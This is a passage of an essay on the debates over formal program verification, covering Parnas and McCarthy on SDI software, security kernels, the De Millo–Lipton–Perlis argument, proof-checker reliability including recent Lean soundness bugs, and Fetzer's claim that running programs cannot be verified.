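False data from a damaged sensor raise the same difficulty. A program can reject a reading that breaks a stated rule, such as one that shows an object moving a thousand miles in a second, and people can prove that it does so. A proof offers no protection from a reading that is wrong but plausible, unless the program can compare it with another source. Parnas is therefore right about "unknown" failures and errors, but he understates what people could prove about failures they had described beforehand.

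### The supporters' case

McCarthy (1985), in a letter dated July 31, accused scientists who called the software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against missile defense. He claimed only that mathematical techniques existed for proving parts of a program correct and checking the proofs by computer. He relied more on simulated battles and on AT&T's telephone switching software, which by his account had 50 million lines and worked as soon as the company turned it on. He did not claim that anyone had proved any part of that software correct, so the example is better evidence that large programs can work than that proofs can make them work.

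McCarthy had been bolder in the drafts. One paragraph in his file says there is time to develop the necessary verification techniques alongside the hardware. A note in the file marks that paragraph for deletion, and the letter of July 31 does not contain it. A week later, in *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he wrote only that there were mathematical and simulation methods "whose possibilities have not been fully explored".

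McCarthy's main claim was that no principle of computer science rules out ten million correct lines of code. This is true, and it is a fair reply to people who spoke of inherent limits on software reliability. But the lack of such a principle is weak evidence that people can write the code by a deadline. It doesn't rebut Parnas, who based his forecast on experience with real projects and said he did not expect 20 more years of research to let him build the system.

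McCarthy and Parnas also had different goals in mind. In November 1986 the magazine *Computer* ran a report headed "Can Software for the Strategic Defense Initiative Ever Be Error-Free?" McCarthy had already rejected that standard in his drafts, writing that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect". An attacker who expects to lose half his missiles may decide not to attack. For that purpose, proofs of some parts of the software might have been a useful addition to testing. But Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that a defense nobody trusts would not let the country abandon deterrence. He thought that trust could come only from actual use, so proofs would have had to replace the experience of a nuclear war to meet Reagan's goal.

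### Security kernels and the A1 grade

The Defense Department had been paying for verification for a different reason, to let people with different security clearances share a computer without secrets leaking from one to another. Testing is particularly weak here because a spy will look for a case the testers missed. The favored solution was a security kernel, a small part of the operating system that checks every attempt to read or write data. If the kernel is correct, the other programs on the machine can't break the security rules, even if they are full of mistakes or were written by a spy.

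The basic rules are short enough to prove something about on the spot. Give every file and every running program a level, such as 2 for secret and 3 for top secret. A program may read a file only if its own level is at least as high as the file's, and it may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own. If program p reads from file a and writes to file b, then

level(a) ≤ level(p) ≤ level(b).

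So nothing that p copies can end up at a lower level than where it started. The same is true of any chain of copies, since each copy goes to the same level or a higher one. The developers still have to show that the kernel enforces the rules.

A1 was the top grade in the Defense Department's 1983 computer security criteria, known as the Orange Book. To earn it, developers had to write a formal model of their security rules and a formal specification of the system's design, and show that the design obeyed the rules, using proofs as far as the available tools allowed. They also had to show that the code matched the design, but an informal argument was enough. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn the grade. In 1987 Borning wrote that proofs of this kind, which compare a design with a few simply stated requirements, were in some practical use, mainly for security, but that proofs about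 programs were still very much a research subject.

Even security kernels had the gap that Smith described. Suppose a top secret program fills the disk, and a secret program detects that no room is left. The first has sent the second a signal without breaking either rule, because the rules cover only reading and writing files. The Orange Book required developers to search for such covert channels separately.

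These proofs still show that people can verify something valuable without specifying everything a system should do. The security rules do not depend on what the users are working on. A missile defense could have had similar requirements, such as that no interceptor fires before a commander's release order arrives, or that simulated data never reach a live display. Both can be stated without knowing what Soviet decoys look like. Parnas wrote that, with the requirements unspecified, he would not know what a proof meant if he had one. He was right about a proof that the defense would work, but his claim is too sweeping for properties like these. Proving them would have offered protection against some accidents but not against Soviet missiles, since a system that never fires could satisfy both.

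### A proof for a missile defense spacecraft

Eight years after the resignation, a team verified some software for the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the project. The software was for the Midcourse Space Experiment (MSX), a spacecraft meant to track objects in the middle part of a missile's flight. *Specification and Correctness Proofs of the MSX Ada Software* (Menas, Bouler and Doner, 1993) describes a year's work on about 1,000 lines of the spacecraft's tracking software, written in the programming language Ada. The team's employer, the Aerospace Corporation, prepared the report for the Defense Department at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters.

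The software received commands, assembled them into messages and stored the messages in memory, where they changed the settings used for tracking. Menas and colleagues tried to prove that the software assembled each message as specified. They succeeded for 57 of the 61 kinds of message that changed these settings. The other four were so long that the proofs ran out of memory. An early proof for an input of three commands had produced a record of more than 350 pages. The researchers estimated that they spent more than half their time fixing mistakes in the verifier or dealing with its time and storage requirements.

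Two of the obstacles on Parnas's list remained. The original software was in effect four processes whose steps could interleave, which the verifier could not handle. The team therefore rewrote them as procedures that ran in a fixed order. With that order, the queue of waiting messages never held more than one, so it could not overflow. Menas and colleagues acknowledged that they would expect any errors to be in such boundary cases. They also replaced a routine that checked incoming data for corruption with one that always reported the data as good, which was harmless only because the proof assumed good data.

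They said they had not verified the original program. A failure in the simplified version would have let them construct a test to expose the same mistake in the original, but success did not rule out mistakes in the cases they had removed. The project also doesn't refute Parnas's claim about battle management software, because it didn't involve software of that type. Before the proofs began, the team found two errors in the spacecraft's software by reading the code and corresponding with the laboratory that wrote it. The laboratory had not yet tested the code extensively, so ordinary testing might have found the errors too.

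## Whether a proof can be believed if nobody reads it

Few people would want to read the 350-page record that the MSX team's verifier produced for an input of three commands. Fourteen years earlier, the American computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof nobody reads should not make anyone more confident in a program. They thought mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, use and rework its proof, and that proofs about programs can't earn the same trust because they are too long and dull for anyone to do this.

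Smith, by contrast, grants that the proof is valid but doubts that it shows enough about the world. In his traffic light example, the cyclist would be left waiting however many logicians had checked the proof. De Millo and colleagues doubt that we have good reason to accept such a proof at all. Their doubt applies even to a program that only does arithmetic, where Smith saw no gap between model and world.

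### How a theorem earns trust

De Millo and colleagues begin with the fact that mathematicians often publish incorrect proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof supporting the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own.

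So a proof alone settles little, and De Millo and colleagues describe how mathematicians then test it. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague at a blackboard, and reconsiders it if the colleague is unconvinced. If the proof survives, he circulates a draft, and then referees and other readers examine it. People who believe the theorem restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it to prove other things, and any of these steps may reveal a mistake. Mathematicians do this only for theorems that interest them, and ignore most of the roughly 200,000 they publish each year.

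People don't read proofs of programs the way mathematicians read each other's proofs. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines into a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof. It consists of shallow substitutions that nobody would sketch on a napkin for a friend, so people must either believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith" or not believe it at all. Some supporters of verification had conceded that it was impractical for most programs but said it was worth the trouble for air traffic control and missile systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that nobody would read the proofs, however great the benefit.

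The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already attacked an earlier version, which the three presented at a conference in January 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs are unconvincing. But he thought they had assumed their conclusion by describing proofs of programs as so long, ugly and boring that nobody would want to share them. They had suggested 66 lines of proof for each line of program, about the same ratio as in the later story of the 300 lines. Dijkstra called this a caricature and said that scientists in the field were busily exchanging better methods.

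Barwise, writing ten years after the article, thought it less harmful for proofs of programs to be dull. In his limited experience, such proofs seldom required much ingenuity, and he thought that if one did, something was probably suspicious about the program.

### Eleven letters

In November 1979 *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article, printed eleven letters about it under the heading "Comments on Social Processes and Proofs." Nine were broadly favorable. One business manager was pleased to learn why he didn't need to look for correctness proofs of his company's programs.

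Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, was one of the two who disagreed. He compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. To him, a program without a demonstration of its correctness was like a conjecture. He also used the article's praise of mathematicians to argue against it. The same issue of the journal contained its rules for publishing programs, which covered Fortran dialects and indentation but did not require any demonstration that a program was correct. Lamport argued that if the ordinary standards of mathematicians are good enough, the journal should hold programmers to them.

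W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered seventeen passages one by one. To show that people do get excited about proofs of programs, he described one that sorts 100 numbers. It compares the number at position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves one position forward. Otherwise it swaps them and moves one position back, or forward if it is already at the start. A colleague could not prove that this ever stops, because I keep rising and falling. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting every pair of numbers that is out of order, adjacent or not, and he rushed back to tell him. If U is the number of such pairs, the quantity that always decreases is

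2U − I + 99.

| What happens | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, move forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, move back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start, move forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |

The quantity can't go below 0, because I is at most 99 while the program is still comparing. It can't start above 9,998, because 100 numbers have 4,950 pairs. The program must therefore stop.

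De Millo and colleagues replied that this supported their case. Maurer could think about the program on the highway because it was short, clean and interesting. They doubted he would do the same for the part of a company's accounting software that prints reports. Neither side denied that people read proofs about algorithms. They disagreed about the rest of the code, and here Maurer had a better argument. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and at first they objected to compilers for much the same reasons. Nobody reads a compiler's output either, he wrote, but people trust the compiler. He hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

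The comparison is not quite fair, because people tend to notice a faulty compiler when programs misbehave, but they wouldn't notice a verifier that wrongly approves a correct program. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out, reasonably for 1979, that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing, only the word of the people who did it.

According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, their article led to less funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field.

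### Adding up small proofs

De Millo and colleagues took one defense of verification more seriously than the others. According to this defense, people can already verify small algorithms with proofs that other people read, and large systems consist of such algorithms, so the proof of a large system will be the sum of many small, readable ones.

They accepted the first part and rejected the second. By one estimate, more than half the code in a real system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. They also thought programs lack continuity. Changing one line, or even one bit, can wreck a program in ways nobody can predict, so they saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by one line.

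Maurer called this one of the article's most important fallacies. A change that wrecks a correct program makes it incorrect, and an incorrect program has no proof of correctness. A programmer who carefully changes one correct program into another can keep most of the old proof, because the unchanged subroutines still do what they did before. Verifying a system with a main program and n subroutines takes n + 1 proofs. Hoare had made the same point about reusing proofs of subroutines.

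Maurer was right about the logic, but his own figures show why the skeptics were unimpressed. He offered to prove a two-page check-printing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. He wrote that verification had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". De Millo and colleagues had predicted that the verifier's message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program. They were wrong, since the operating system kernel seL4 has been verified, but for many years they were right about how much effort verification took.

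### A checker in place of readers

Robert Pollack, a computer scientist then at Aarhus University, wrote *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) as a direct reply to the article's main argument. He agreed that a proof becomes believable only through the social habits of mathematicians. But he argued that people need not take a machine-checked proof on faith, because they can apply those habits to the program that checks it.

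A proof checker reads a file containing every step of a formal proof. Each line gives a statement, the rule that justifies it and the earlier lines it depends on. Suppose line 12 is {P} C1; C2 {Q}, and cites Hoare's sequence rule and lines 5 and 9. The checker tests whether line 5 has the form {P} C1 {M} and line 9 the form {M} C2 {Q}, with the same M in both. If so, it goes on to line 13. Otherwise, it rejects the proof. The test is the same whether someone spent weeks looking for M or a buggy program guessed it.

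The checker can be small because it doesn't have to find proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes one for showing that machine code is safe to execute, in which the part that people must trust has fewer than 2,700 lines. Pollack thought such a program need be no harder to understand than an ordinary proof in a journal, and a person who has understood it can rely on it for every proof it checks. But he repeats J Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, a well-known theorem prover, was for a time longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it, so a doubter would have had less to read by going through the proofs themselves.

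Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two ways to keep the trusted part small. One is to store the whole proof so that anyone can recheck it with an independent program, as Pollack proposed. The other is named after LCF, an early proof assistant (a program that helps people construct and check formal proofs). In this approach, the programming language allows only a few functions, those that implement the rules of logic, to create anything of the type "theorem". The rest of the software may be large and faulty, but it can create theorems only by calling those functions.

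Length is much less of an obstacle when a machine checks a proof than when a person reads it. De Millo and colleagues had argued that formal proofs would be impossibly long. They cited a result that a computer able to decide the truth of any simple formula of up to a thousand bits would have to fill the observable universe. Dijkstra replied that mathematicians choose which theorems to prove and can avoid the hopeless ones. Maurer estimated that formalizing an ordinary proof makes it ten to a hundred times as long. But he also calculated that a computer of the time could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours.

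### What still has to be trusted

In one of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked who would verify the verifier, and who would then verify the verifier's verifier. *A self-verifying theorem prover* gives a partial answer, with eleven levels of proof checker. Each level comes with a proof that anything it accepts can also be proved at Level 1, the simplest, and people can check all these proofs using Level 1 alone. They still have to trust Level 1, as well as the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Pollack's remedy is to repeat the check on different machines with different compilers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake.

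Small checkers do contain mistakes. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed two within a week in its kernel, the part that makes the final check. The second became known after Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and the same flaw would have let it accept any statement. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a formal report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

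An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw. But according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), one proof could exploit both this flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. A second checker is therefore better protection against honest mistakes than against someone looking for weaknesses in both. Trusting the kernel is not enough either. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

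These cases support Pollack's argument more than they undermine it. People used the checker, tried to break it, reported its flaws and fixed them, much as mathematicians do with an important theorem. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2025) reports finding another flaw while verifying a checker for Lean in Lean itself.

Barwise questioned what a checker checks. Mathematicians wrote proofs for thousands of years before logicians defined a formal proof as a sequence of sentences that follows certain rules. Barwise regarded this definition as a mathematical model of proof. Fetzer dismissed the proofs in journals as mere sketches of formal ones, and Barwise thought he had mistaken the model for the real thing. Like other models, this one leaves things out. For example, a mathematician may prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule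 for this.

The omission is inconvenient, because someone may have to write out the other cases, but it doesn't make a checker unsafe, as accepting bad arguments would. Barwise was fairly confident that the usual formal systems don't accept them, although logicians had needed many attempts to get the rules right, and some published versions had allowed invalid reasoning. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) also looks back at the 1979 article and agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but doesn't think this is much to worry about.

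### Whether it is the right theorem

Pollack divided the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?", but only a person can answer "What theorem is it?", because that requires comparing the formal statement with what people meant. That person can skip the proof and read only the final statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions.

This is a small task for Fermat's Last Theorem, Pollack's example, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a program, the statement is that the program meets its specification, and De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that a real specification can be about as long as the program. The payroll of the French national railroad involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for downhill. A checker would catch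 a faulty step in a proof about the payroll program, but if someone had miscopied the uphill rate into the specification, it would accept a proof that the program pays the wrong amount.

They argued that some code has no natural specification. The only standard for SYNCHEM, a program for synthesizing organic chemicals, was whether it succeeded in synthesizing one. They also mentioned the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm, which engineers used for years because it worked better than its predecessor, although nobody could prove that it would. This example is weaker, because someone could still prove that a program using the algorithm gives correct answers. People can also prove limited properties of code that has no complete specification, as the developers of security kernels did. A company might want proof that its software never prints the same check twice, even if nobody can formally define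 what makes an error message helpful.

Richard Hill, of a market research company in Switzerland, sent the journal figures on how often specifications are the problem. In a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, maintenance and enhancement took 48 percent of staff time. Of that, 40 percent went on enhancements for users and 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. That is about 19 percent of all staff time for enhancements and 8 percent for repairs, and proofs would have reduced only the time spent on repairs. But the survey covered ordinary business software, where a mistake is usually tolerable, and some of the enhancements must have met needs that did not exist when the programs were written.

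Another correspondent, Joshua Turner of the Penn Mutual insurance company, came close to Smith's idea of relative consistency six years before Smith. He wrote that a specification a verifier can use is itself a kind of program, so a verifier can show only that two encodings do the same thing, and both may be wrong. De Millo and colleagues added that if writing the specification is less prone to error than programming, there is no reason to write the program. The division example is a counterexample, because its specification is easier to get right than a loop but doesn't tell a machine how to find the quotient and remainder.

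De Millo and colleagues also worried about how designers would behave once they believed in a proof. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. A reliable proof checker would rightly make designers more confident that a program meets its specification. But if they then removed the safeguards, nothing would limit the damage when the specification was wrong.

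## Fetzer's claim that running programs cannot be verified

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988, James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, argued that nobody knows for certain what a computer will do when it executes a program. On his account, this would be true of the division program even if a checker that everyone trusts had accepted a proof about it and a careful reader had confirmed that the proof established the right theorem. Fetzer agreed with De Millo and colleagues that verification was bound to fail, but he thought their reason was wrong. In his view, it would fail even if mathematicians willingly read every proof.

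The journal printed at least fourteen letters in response, according to the bibliography in *Philosophy of Computer Science*. Barwise describes the reaction as large and outraged, though some correspondents saw merit in the article and one thought it did not go nearly far enough.

### The argument

By "program" Fetzer usually meant something a machine can execute, so his claim is about running programs, not texts. His argument has four premises.

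1. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so a proof can settle conclusively that it has a certain property.
2. A running program is a physical cause, which makes currents flow and screens change.
3. People can learn what a physical cause will do only from experience, and experience never completely rules out a surprise.
4. A proof gives certainty only about abstract things.

It follows that no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform. Fetzer thought verification seemed possible only because people used "program" in two senses. They proved something about the program as an abstract structure, then claimed the result for the program as "a causal model of a logical structure", a phrase of Fetzer's quoted in Stanford University's *Philosophical Interests in Program Verification*.

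He distinguished two kinds of verification accordingly. Absolute verification is conclusive proof, and people can give it only for claims about abstract objects. Relative verification is inconclusive support for a claim about a physical thing. The division program shows how they fit together:

- If this laptop executes the text as Hoare's rules describe, then given 17 and 5 it will finish with q = 3 and r = 2.
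- This laptop executes the text as Hoare's rules describe.
- So given 17 and 5 it will finish with q = 3 and r = 2.

People can verify the first statement absolutely, and the third follows logically from the other two. But only experience with laptops supports the second, so that experience limits how certain the conclusion can be. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A correctness proof can make this argument valid but can't make it sound.

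Fetzer's argument applies as much to a one-line program that adds two numbers as to missile defense software, because it does not depend on a program's length or purpose. It also applies to testing, since a thousand successful runs do not guarantee that the next one will succeed. The argument is a reason not to expect certainty from either proof or testing, so it does not favor testing over proof.

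### The letter of the ten

The angriest response was a letter to the journal from ten researchers, including David Gries, Peter Neumann and Nancy Leveson. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The researchers said Fetzer had attacked a parody, because nobody in the field had claimed an absolute guarantee of what a program would do on real hardware, and he had cited no one who did. They also accused him of ignoring a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. They said he was wrong to write that programs in assembly language, which is close to a chip's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification.

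Fetzer replied that the exact words "conclusive absolute verification" might not appear in print, but that the idea was in publications he had cited by Hoare and Dijkstra. Hoare's writings only partly support him. In 1969 Hoare hoped for proofs of compilers and circuits as well as programs, but even then he allowed that the electronics might fail, which is the kind of failure Fetzer had in mind.

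Fetzer also quoted a 1986 article in which Hoare called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions. In a letter that Barwise printed in his column, Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Hoare had continued with "However", described these as philosophical and moral principles, and added that "all the actual evidence is against them". Dudley also noticed the words missing from Barwise's quotation of Hoare's 1969 claim. Barwise admitted that he had copied the quotation from Fetzer's article without checking the original. Fetzer told him that earlier drafts had contained an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared.

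So the ten were right that Hoare had not promised the guarantee that Fetzer said was impossible. But some researchers did hope that verification would replace testing, and this might easily have given the public the impression of a guarantee. As late as September 1989, McCarthy described replacing testing as the goal of verification, although he knew that a verified program could go wrong.

Fetzer conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be "literally false", but said he had meant that such programs are no easier to verify than others. He had been thinking of software that handles streams of sensor data, and he now gave the example of cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight. He joked that the ten might like to go along on the missiles and verify each program as the missile generated it. The argument is weak, because a proof about the program that generates the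 others could cover everything it might generate, just as a proof about a compiler covers every text it translates.

His answer about compilers and hardware was better. He said that the compilers and chips people use are also physical things, so proofs about them face the same difficulty. A proof about a chip applies to its design, which is another abstract object. Such proofs are valuable because they shrink the trusted base, but people still have to assume that the transistors work.

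The ten also thought Fetzer had concluded that verification was useless and possibly harmful. He denied this and said he meant that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. The ten also feared that uninformed readers would take the article seriously, and at least one reader did draw the wrong lesson from it. In January 1990 a contributor to an online discussion, signing as Flame Bait, cited the article when telling Decot (1990) that it was doubtful anyone could write a program prover at all. But people had been using such provers for years, and Fetzer's argument is about what their results mean, not whether anyone can build them.

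Much of the letter was addressed to the editors, and Peter Denning, the editor in chief, explained how they had handled the article. It could have gone to John Rushby, who edited the department on dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, who edited the one on social aspects. The executive editor chose Kling because Fetzer presented the article as a philosophical treatment of verification and social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists and took Fetzer through four rounds of revision before recommending it. Denning said this was more rigorous than the journal's policy required. He did not say whether any of the four reviewers worked on verification, which mattered most to the ten. He added that Rushby was organizing a special section on the best work in the field.

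### The gap between a gate and its mathematics

William Bevier, Michael Smith (no relation to Brian Cantwell Smith) and William Young accepted that a physical computer differs from its mathematical description, but argued that this "semantic gap" is small enough to make Fetzer's objections inconsequential. Barwise quotes their example of an AND gate, a circuit that should produce a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. They wrote that physical gates don't always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. But they thought that anyone who denied a relation between the gate and the function would have to deny that physical science is possible.

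Fetzer accepted that people can have good but inconclusive evidence that a gate behaves like the function, and Bevier and colleagues claimed no more than that. They described verification as a physical science that aims to make highly accurate predictions about running programs.

The more gates a chip has and the more often they operate, the smaller the gap must be. Suppose a chip has 100,000 gates and each operates 10 million times a second, for a total of a trillion operations a second. If a gate went wrong only once in a million billion operations, the chip would still make a mistake about every 17 minutes. For the chip to make only one mistake in ten years, its gates could go wrong only about once in 300 billion billion operations. Computers that run for years without a visible error must have extremely reliable gates, so Bevier and colleagues were probably right that the gap seldom matters.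 But people know this from using computers and testing chips, as Fetzer said they must.

### Causes and evidence

The journal then invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute into perspective. According to Barwise, they faulted verification researchers for overselling their work and Fetzer for confusing the reason something is so with a reason for believing that it is so.

Dobson and Randell held that a correctness proof is only evidence that a machine will behave correctly and does not explain why it does. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm but doesn't cause one. A laptop finishes with q = 3 because of the voltages in its circuits, not because somebody proved a theorem. Dobson and Randell also thought people can falsify the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly but never prove it. A proof does show that certain kinds of error are impossible.

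On this view, Fetzer is right about guarantees, but inconclusive evidence can still be excellent. By ruling out a mistake in the division program's loop, a proof eliminates one possible cause of a wrong answer from the laptop, for every pair of inputs at once. People can investigate the remaining possible causes, such as a faulty circuit, in other ways.

### Barwise and applied mathematics

Barwise thought that the dispute between Fetzer and his critics was about one of the oldest puzzles in the philosophy of mathematics, how mathematics can apply to the physical world. If this puzzle made verification impossible, it would also make it impossible to survey land with geometry. People do survey land this way, so he saw no reason why verification should not be another branch of applied mathematics.

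He described two ways of applying mathematics. Surveyors start from axioms about lines and triangles that are nearly true of real ones, and derive conclusions that are also nearly true. More often, people build a model from objects they already understand, such as numbers and sets, and prove theorems about the model. Either way, the result is conditional on the axioms being true or the model fitting the world, and there is usually no way to prove that mathematically. Dudley's letter compares this to predicting a satellite's orbit, which one can do very accurately without claiming to have proved that the satellite will be in a particular small region next week.

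Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it represents. A mathematician may forget the difference while working, he wrote, but has to remember it once the proof is finished. He found the literature on verification unclear about whether its theorems were about models of computers or about computers themselves. When Fetzer forced researchers to choose, they chose real computers and started calling verification a science instead of mathematics. Barwise thought they had given up too much, because they could have kept their theorems about the model and offered separate evidence that real computers fit it.

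Barwise distinguished the abstract program, which proofs are about, from the copy in a machine's memory, which makes the machine do things, much as a novel is different from the copies of it on people's shelves. He was replying to the idea that programs are a special case because they cause a machine to act, while a satellite's equations do not move the satellite. *Program and Code* similarly treats electrons in a memory cell as a physical representation of a program, like marks on paper that represent a function. People can model what the copy causes, and Barwise judged these models to be in "above average shape" compared with other applied mathematics, because we know quite well how computers work.

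Fetzer himself accepted the distinction between pure and applied mathematics and said that his position depended on it. So Barwise disagreed with the conclusion that people have little to gain from verification, not with the premise that certainty is unavailable.

Barwise was more worried about the gap between program correctness and computer system correctness. A proof of program correctness, as he used the term, shows that a program carries out a certain algorithm when a machine executes it. Computer system correctness requires the machine to accomplish the task people want done in the world. To get from the first to the second, someone has to show that the algorithm is the right one for the task, which requires a model of the environment and the users. Jackson and Zave later drew a similar distinction between what the machine does and what must be true around it.

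Barwise expected the models of users to be particularly bad. Such a model may have to include what a user believes about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He wrote that modeling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He attributed many of the bugs in programs already in use to situations or uses that nobody anticipated, rather than to errors in the programs. On this point he cited Brian Cantwell Smith, with whom he had discussed the subject over several years. Barwise thought the problem would be worst in air traffic control and missile defense, where there might be nobody left to correct the model after a failure.

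### A specification that nothing can violate

Ladkin thinks Fetzer's claim is false, not just exaggerated, and that a two-line proof refutes it. His messages in Ladkin (2014), *Scalability of Formal Methods*, and the replies to them set out the idea. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, not a property of the program alone. The specification "P or not P", where P can be any statement, is true whether P is true or false, so every running program satisfies it. In a message from 2019, Ladkin wrote that Fetzer's argument fails because it leaves out specifications altogether.

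Graydon (2014) objected that nobody cares whether a program meets a specification that lets it do anything or nothing. But if the claim is that no proof can ever establish that a physical system meets a specification, one counterexample refutes it, whether or not it is useful. The proof in this case is as secure as a proof can be, since even a melted computer satisfies the specification.

The melted computer also shows why the exception doesn't help anyone who has to rely on a machine. The proof uses no information about the program or the hardware, because the specification rules out no behavior. A useful specification has to exclude something, such as finishing with q = 4 when given 17 and 5. Logic alone cannot rule that out for a physical machine, so the proof needs a premise about the machine, and Fetzer's argument applies to that premise. A specification that permits everything does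 not refute his conclusion that verification could not be a "generally applicable and completely reliable" way to guarantee performance.

Ladkin's clause for unreliable hardware, "either the hardware has failed, or P", is a stronger exception. If a machine's design and program together imply P, and "failed" covers any departure from the design, the clause is certain to be true of the physical machine. Unlike "P or not P", it also helps people diagnose faults. So people can prove interesting conditional statements about physical machines. Fetzer's argument shows that they cannot drop the condition without relying on experience.

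### Eight theses

By early 1990 Fetzer was arguing online with Charlie Martin of Duke University, who wrote proofs of his own programs by hand. Fetzer admitted that the exchange had been less than a model of academic discourse. To get something useful from it, he posted *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), which separates eight positions that people had been confusing with one another.

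| Thesis | Fetzer's verdict |
|---|---|
| T1. Formal proofs can conclusively guarantee a program's performance | False |
| T2. They can provide only relative, inconclusive evidence of it | True |
| T3. They should be the only method of assessing software reliability | False |
| T4. They should be the main method | False |
| T5. They should be one method among several | True |
| T6. Verification always requires formal proofs | False |
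| T7. It always requires sketches of proofs | Open to debate |
| T8. It always requires deductive reasoning | True |

Martin answered that he found effectively nothing in it to disagree with. The ten had not defended T1 either, since they complained that nobody held it. Fetzer and many of his opponents therefore agreed on the question his 1988 article was about, and much of the quarrel had been over who believed the opposite.

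T4 was more open to disagreement. Fetzer had argued against it in a debate at the ACM's 1990 computer science conference. Martin wondered who had chosen the statement under debate and wrote that he would have hated to be Ardis or Gries, two of the ten.

Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois rejected T1 to T5. He wrote that nothing guarantees a program's performance, and certainly not testing. But he disliked the word "inconclusive", because a proof does let you conclude that the program has no "dumb coding errors". This is compatible with T2 if the conclusion is about the program's text. On T3 to T5, he thought proofs make software more reliable but are not a way of assessing its reliability.

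Fetzer concluded from the list that people could rely on proofs alone for a video game, but needed more testing and prototypes as the consequences of failure grew more serious. Martin doubted that proofs were enough even for a game, since they don't show whether anyone will enjoy playing it. Fetzer was right to want more testing when lives are at stake, but that is no reason to want less proof, since tests and proofs find different mistakes.

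In 2025 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson reached a similar verdict in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. McCarthy's stated goal suggests that such people existed. Paulson also objects that E = mc² is a mathematical theorem with dramatic effects in the real world. Fetzer could reply that people believe the equation describes the world because experiments support the theory behind it, which is what he meant by relative verification.

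Paulson's better evidence comes from the tests that people still run on the verified kernel seL4. They test code that the proof assumes to be correct, unverified configurations, and the system's speed. They also check whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended. But Paulson doesn't think testing alone would be enough. An experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will handle on a steep hill. Paulson writes that a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

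### Fetzer's gap and Smith's

Fetzer lists Smith's paper in the references of *Philosophical aspects of program verification* (1991). Both men said that proofs do not extend to the physical world, but Fetzer meant the gap between a program and the machine that executes it, while Smith meant the gap between the part of the world people want to affect and the model they use to write the program and specification.

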